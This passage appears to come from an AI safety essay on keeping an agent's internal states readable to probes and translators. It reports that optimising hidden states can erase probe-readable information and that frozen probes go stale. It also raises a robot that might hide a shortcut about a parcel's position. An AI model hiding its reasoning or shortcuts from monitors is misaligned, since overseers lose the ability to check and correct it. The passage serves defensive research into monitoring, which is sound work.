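Some training on translations may be safe if it rewards the agent for being readable, whatever the translation reveals. In Dingeto's experiments, an objective that brought hidden states closer to their reconstructions removed information that a probe could previously read, and a frozen probe went out of date as the model's representations shifted. Training the model to keep chosen facts readable, using labels known to be true, worked better. For the robot, the designers could give a bonus whenever a translator recovers the parcel's true position from the latent state, using the simulator to check the answer. A readable shortcut would earn the same bonus as readable proper work, so the robot would gain nothing by hiding where it left the parcel.
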